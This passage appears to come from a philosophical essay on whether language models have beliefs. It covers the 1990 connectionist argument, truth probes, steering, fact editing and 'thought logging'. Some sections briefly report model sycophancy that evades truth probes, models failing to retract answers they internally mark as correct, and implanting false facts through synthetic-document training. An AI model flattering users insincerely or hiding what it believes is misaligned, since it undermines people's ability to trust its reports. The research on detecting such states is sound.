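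No part of the network stores only "Dogs have fur". The code for "Dogs have fins" is 11000011 00001100, and the code for "Dogs have fur" has a 1 everywhere this code does. If inputs of 0 contribute nothing, the network accepts "Dogs have fur" using all the weights it uses to reject "Dogs have fins".

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences represented the proposition that fish have eggs. In older computer models of memory, each proposition had its own node, so anyone could point to the node for a new proposition or delete it. Ramsey and colleagues add that countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur but would have nothing else in common that a theory of networks could describe. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats people who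 believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions about them.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained separately on the same sixteen propositions might also differ in many places. A more informative test would have been to take the trained Network A and look for the smallest change that added the proposition about eggs.

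The conclusion is also conditional. If the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, then beliefs, like phlogiston, don't exist, but Ramsey and colleagues offered no argument that the best account would be such a network. They considered the objection that the networks might store propositions separately in some unnoticed way, just as a word processor can delete a single sentence even when its parts are scattered across memory. They admitted that they couldn't rule this out and that finding such a hidden system would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely.

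Other critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the hidden units. For example, "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas beliefs can last for years. You have probably long believed that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it.

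### Whether a belief that is spread out can be a cause

The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a way to identify the belief that caused an action without finding a separate part of the network for it. As Stich describes the proposal, we ask what would have happened if the agent had lacked the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. The belief about the crash is therefore a cause of the call, and the belief about cats isn't.

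Stich objects that Clark's test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau actually reasoned from his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his reasoning.

This objection is less serious for a language model, because researchers can examine the run that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers that McKinley wasn't alive in 1905. The answer may have depended on his assassination in 1901, or on the fact that Theodore Roosevelt became president because McKinley had died. Deleting the first fact might leave the answer unchanged, since the model could still produce it from the second. But researchers might be able to trace which internal states contributed to the original answer, as others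 did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. This would show which fact the model used only if they could match some of those states to the two facts. Even then, it wouldn't satisfy Clark that the model was a believer, because he requires believers to grasp the relevant concepts and to have conscious lives.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. Egan points out that this follows only if a representation has to be in one place to have effects, and they never argue that it does. By analogy, geneticists can truly say that the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the condition even if its chemical structure isn't a significant unit in the laws of biochemistry. The example isn't ideal, because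 the chemical change behind the disease is well understood, but Egan's point doesn't depend on it.

Egan applies the same reasoning to separateness. She cites a very simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel whose representations were distributed but could be added or deleted one at a time. So beliefs could be separate in the sense that Henry can lose one at a time, even if they overlap completely in the weights. In her view, folk psychology requires beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour but does not require brains or networks to produce them in any particular way.

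Her reply seems right about what the 1990 argument failed to establish, but it leaves open an empirical question about language models. The model's answers about McKinley might come from a state that is spread across the network but still specifically about his death, or they might come from the network as a whole, with no state specifically about his death.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers have mostly approached this question with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The method resembles using a brain scan to work out whether someone considering a claim thinks it is true. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it was heavily inspired by neuroscience research that decodes what a person's brain represents from patterns of activity in scans.

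To build a truth probe, researchers write many sentences that they know to be true or false and feed them to the model one at a time. For each sentence, they record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because information in these networks passes from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. These activations form a vector, h, of several thousand numbers. The researchers then train the probe to predict from h alone whether the sentence is true, and test it on sentences that weren't used in training.

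A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, written w · h. It then adds a constant, b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose h had only two numbers, and training had produced w = (2, 1) and b = −1. If "McKinley was assassinated" gave h = (1.5, 0.5), the total would be 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which converts to a probability of about 92 per cent. If "McKinley died of pneumonia" gave h = (−0.5, 1), the total would be −1, which converts to about 27 per cent. The weights in w define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if moving along it leads from the activations of false sentences to those of true ones.

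*Understanding Large Language Models* describes one such probe, which reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model, and correctly classified 94 per cent of a test set of clear truths and lies. Since layer 12 is in the first half of the network, the model seems to have information about truth well before it produces an answer.

### What two early methods actually detected

A high score doesn't show that a probe is reading beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined two methods that other researchers had presented as ways to read them. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained their probe on sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had used no labels and instead looked for a feature of the activations that took opposite values for a sentence and its negation.

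Levinstein and Herrmann tested LLaMA 30b, which is now a very old model. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences about common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, while guessing would score about 50 per cent. Accuracy was this low even when the probe's training had included other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also fragile.

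A probe could get such a result by ignoring "not". It would then classify about 80 per cent of the plain sentences correctly but only about 20 per cent of their negations, an average of 50 per cent if there are equal numbers of each. It might be detecting, for instance, that "Paris", "capital" and "France" are associated.

Negations are easy to add to a probe's training set, and newer models may also be easier to probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines how truth directions carry over to logically altered sentences and to question answering. More capable models had more consistent directions, particularly under negation, but some models had no consistent direction.

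But Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that these methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if models do have beliefs. Their argument resembles Friedman and Duede's about internal states that seem to track truth. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and the true ones share other properties, such as being widely believed, that a probe might learn instead. Removing the labels doesn't help, because the probe then looks for a property that is true of a sentence and false of its negation, or the reverse, and "most Westerners believe this" also tends to fit that pattern.

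Researchers can separate some of these properties by choosing the sentences carefully. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to speak as historical figures and compared claims each figure would have accepted with claims on the same topic he would have rejected. All the claims are false today, so a probe that responded differently to the two groups couldn't simply be tracking present-day truth.

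### Four tests for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein respond to these failures with four requirements. They look inside the network because they think behaviour alone reveals less about a language model than about a person. A person will usually try to win a bet for money, but a model can't collect the winnings, and nobody knows whether it cares about money. The table applies their requirements to McKinley.

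| Requirement | What it means | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on facts that the model should know | Read sentences about how well-known presidents died that weren't in the probe's training set |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically, and don't depend on wording | Compare "McKinley was assassinated" with its negation, a paraphrase, and "McKinley was assassinated and Paris is in France" |
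| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for every subject | Train the probe on geography and test it on McKinley |
| Use | The model draws on the state when it decides what to output | Alter the state and see whether the model's answers about McKinley change |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though believers can be wrong. They argue that attributing beliefs to a model is partly meant to explain its success, and that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones do. They restrict the requirement to settled facts for the same reason that someone interpreting an unknown language would start with remarks about the weather before trying those about monetary policy. A test of coherence can also cover unsettled questions, because it doesn't require anyone to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a coherent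 model becomes more confident that the number is even, it should become less confident that the number is odd.

All four requirements come in degrees, and none is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell had relied on accuracy, and Burns and colleagues on a kind of coherence.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements to a range of models. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a network's layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on undemanding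 versions of functionalism.

Their evidence for uniformity is that probes trained on varied data found a truth direction that was consistent across subjects. This evidence is limited, because a probe could find such a direction even if the network had no single marker for truth. Suppose a network made one number positive for true statements about history and another positive for true statements about geography, and otherwise left both at zero. A probe trained on both subjects could add the two numbers and classify every sentence correctly. Training on one subject and testing on another is a harder test, and the results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions are general and others are specific to one domain. Posttraining moved sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, further away from other kinds of truth and falsehood.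 As a result, probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy. A probe that correctly classified "McKinley was assassinated" might therefore miss the same model's insincere agreement with a user who insisted he died of pneumonia.

Use is the most important requirement for functionalists and representationalists, and researchers usually test it by steering. They add a multiple of the truth direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw. In the two-number example, setting α to 1 would change the vector for pneumonia from (−0.5, 1) to (1.5, 2) and raise the probe's reading from about 27 per cent to about 98. Researchers then check whether the model also treats the sentence as true.

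*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives an example in which steering affected more than a yes-or-no answer. Models often failed to retract wrong answers even when they had the knowledge to recognise them as wrong. Probes suggested that this was because the models internally marked the answers they kept as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, regardless of the truth. Steering this internal mark changed whether a model retracted its answer. The mark is quite like a belief, because it can be false and still guide what the model does next.

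But a probe can also read something that has almost no effect on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares the parts of a network that contribute to a probe's score with the parts that contribute to the model's answer. Removing parts that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but hardly ever changed the answer, while removing parts that mattered only to the answer changed it every time and barely affected the probe's score. Removing parts that mattered to both changed the answer in between 17 and 78 per cent of cases. The study covers several concepts, and a good truth probe might do better, but a probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

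### Changing one fact

A truth direction is something that all true sentences share, so even one that passed all four tests wouldn't be the belief that McKinley was assassinated. Researchers can look for that particular belief by trying to change it. To try to make a model believe that he died of pneumonia, for example, they could state this in the prompt. They could also edit the weights directly, by finding those that seem to store the fact and calculating a small change that produces the new answer. Or they could have another model write thousands of newspaper reports, textbook pages and letters in which McKinley dies of pneumonia, and then train the model on them.

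Slocum and colleagues found that direct editing failed to implant facts deeply, although it comes closest to deleting one node from a diagram and so looks like the most promising way to show that beliefs are separate. Prompting also failed, but training on synthetic documents often succeeded. The researchers challenged the models, set them tasks that depended on remote consequences of a fact, and used probes to check whether a model represented the fact in the same way as genuine knowledge.

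The edit's remote consequences matter most in testing whether the model's belief has changed. Four of the eight presidents who died in office were assassinated, so a model that believed McKinley died of pneumonia should say three when asked how many were. It should still say that Roosevelt succeeded McKinley. It would also need a new explanation of why the authorities executed Leon Czolgosz and why the Secret Service began guarding presidents. If only its answer to "How did McKinley die?" changed, the edit would have left most of the old belief in place.

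A good edit therefore can't change just one thing. Egan makes a similar point about people with the example of Henry, who forgets that he unplugged the phone, and so also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Propositional modularity requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same, such as the belief that Lincoln was assassinated. A convincing demonstration would have to show, for many facts, that an edit changed the beliefs that follow from the edited one and left unrelated beliefs alone.

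Training on synthetic documents does better on the consequences of a new belief, but this gives little reason to think that the belief is stored in a separate place. The training can adjust weights throughout the network, much as Ramsey and colleagues had to retrain their network to add a proposition about eggs. They also considered the objection that people don't learn this way. If someone tells Henry where his keys are, he remembers it at once, without massive retraining. The closest a language model comes to this is reading a sentence in its prompt, and facts that models learned from a prompt turned out to be shallow.

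Even facts implanted with synthetic documents were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and the probes could tell them apart from real knowledge. This would make sense if the way the network represents a fact depends on related facts. The cause of McKinley's death probably isn't basic in this sense, since little else would have to change with it. But even if the probes couldn't distinguish the implanted claim that he died of pneumonia from real knowledge, they might be detecting what is common in the training text, which thousands of documents about pneumonia would also have changed.

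### Reading a model's attitudes

Most research on the internal workings of neural networks describes them in terms of activations, weights and circuits. Chalmers argues that researchers should also aim for propositional interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside a network in terms of attitudes to propositions. According to *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, this approach is attractive because propositions such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" are an intuitive way to capture the information in a network's states. Friedman and Duede connect the approach with practical decisions, such as when to trust a model and how to steer it, because people usually make such decisions about one another by working out what the other person thinks and wants.

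Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, his term for building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. For example, while a model corrected a museum's database, the log might record that it believed McKinley was assassinated, noticed that the database listed pneumonia as the cause of death, wanted the database to be accurate, and intended to change the entry. A reader of the log could then see whether the model changed the entry because of what it believed about McKinley or because a user had asked for the change.

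Truth probes provide only part of this. They classify sentences that researchers give them, so they don't reveal which propositions the model is relying on when nobody has asked about them. Finding that the states for "McKinley", "Czolgosz" and "kill" are all active isn't enough either, because the same would be true of a model that believed McKinley had killed Czolgosz. Researchers also need to identify the model's attitude to a proposition. A model writing a story in which McKinley survives has to represent his survival without believing that it happened, and a log that didn't record this difference would be useless for detecting lies.

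The programme need not assume that each belief has its own part of the network. A log could be accurate even if researchers worked out every entry from activity spread across thousands of units, as long as the entries correctly described what guided the model. The programme is therefore compatible with Egan's view of folk psychology and with much of what Ramsey and colleagues say about networks.

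### What is left of the 1990 argument

Ramsey and colleagues thought that in networks like theirs it made no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition had helped produce an answer. That view is hard to maintain about large language models, because researchers can edit a stored fact, change whether a model classifies a sentence as true, and trace how separate facts combine in an answer. The results are often disappointing, but one wouldn't expect any results if the question were senseless.

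Ramsey, Stich and Garon admitted that a hidden system of separate beliefs would seriously undermine their 1990 argument, but researchers haven't found one. Truth directions are interpretable and affect behaviour, but they aren't separate beliefs. The reply about kangaroos also applies to them, because a probe shows how the network treats a sentence while processing it, not what the network stores the rest of the time. The network stores information in its weights, where the most local changes have had the shallowest effects. So a language model may well lack propositional modularity in the strong sense that their argument uses. This would show that it has no beliefs only if beliefs required such modularity, and Egan gives a good reason to doubt that they do. None of this shows whether people have beliefs, since the argument about people depended on how human memory works, and developers don't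 build language models as theories of human memory.

On an interpretationist view, a model can have beliefs even if the hidden system doesn't exist. Stich concedes that on a view like Dennett's, no discovery about the mechanism could show that a creature lacks beliefs if it behaves in the right way. Internal findings can still help an interpretationist predict how a model will behave in untested situations. An interpretationist who adds a condition to exclude Block's look-up machine needs to know that the answers don't come from a table, but nothing more about the mechanism.

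The difference between interpretationism and representationalism matters most when a model's behavior conflicts with what a probe finds inside it. Suppose a model answers every query about McKinley correctly and corrects the museum's database, but a probe that has worked well elsewhere marks "McKinley was assassinated" as false. An interpretationist will conclude that the probe is wrong. A representationalist has to consider that the model may not believe what it says, and would want to know whether the state the probe reads affects what the model does.
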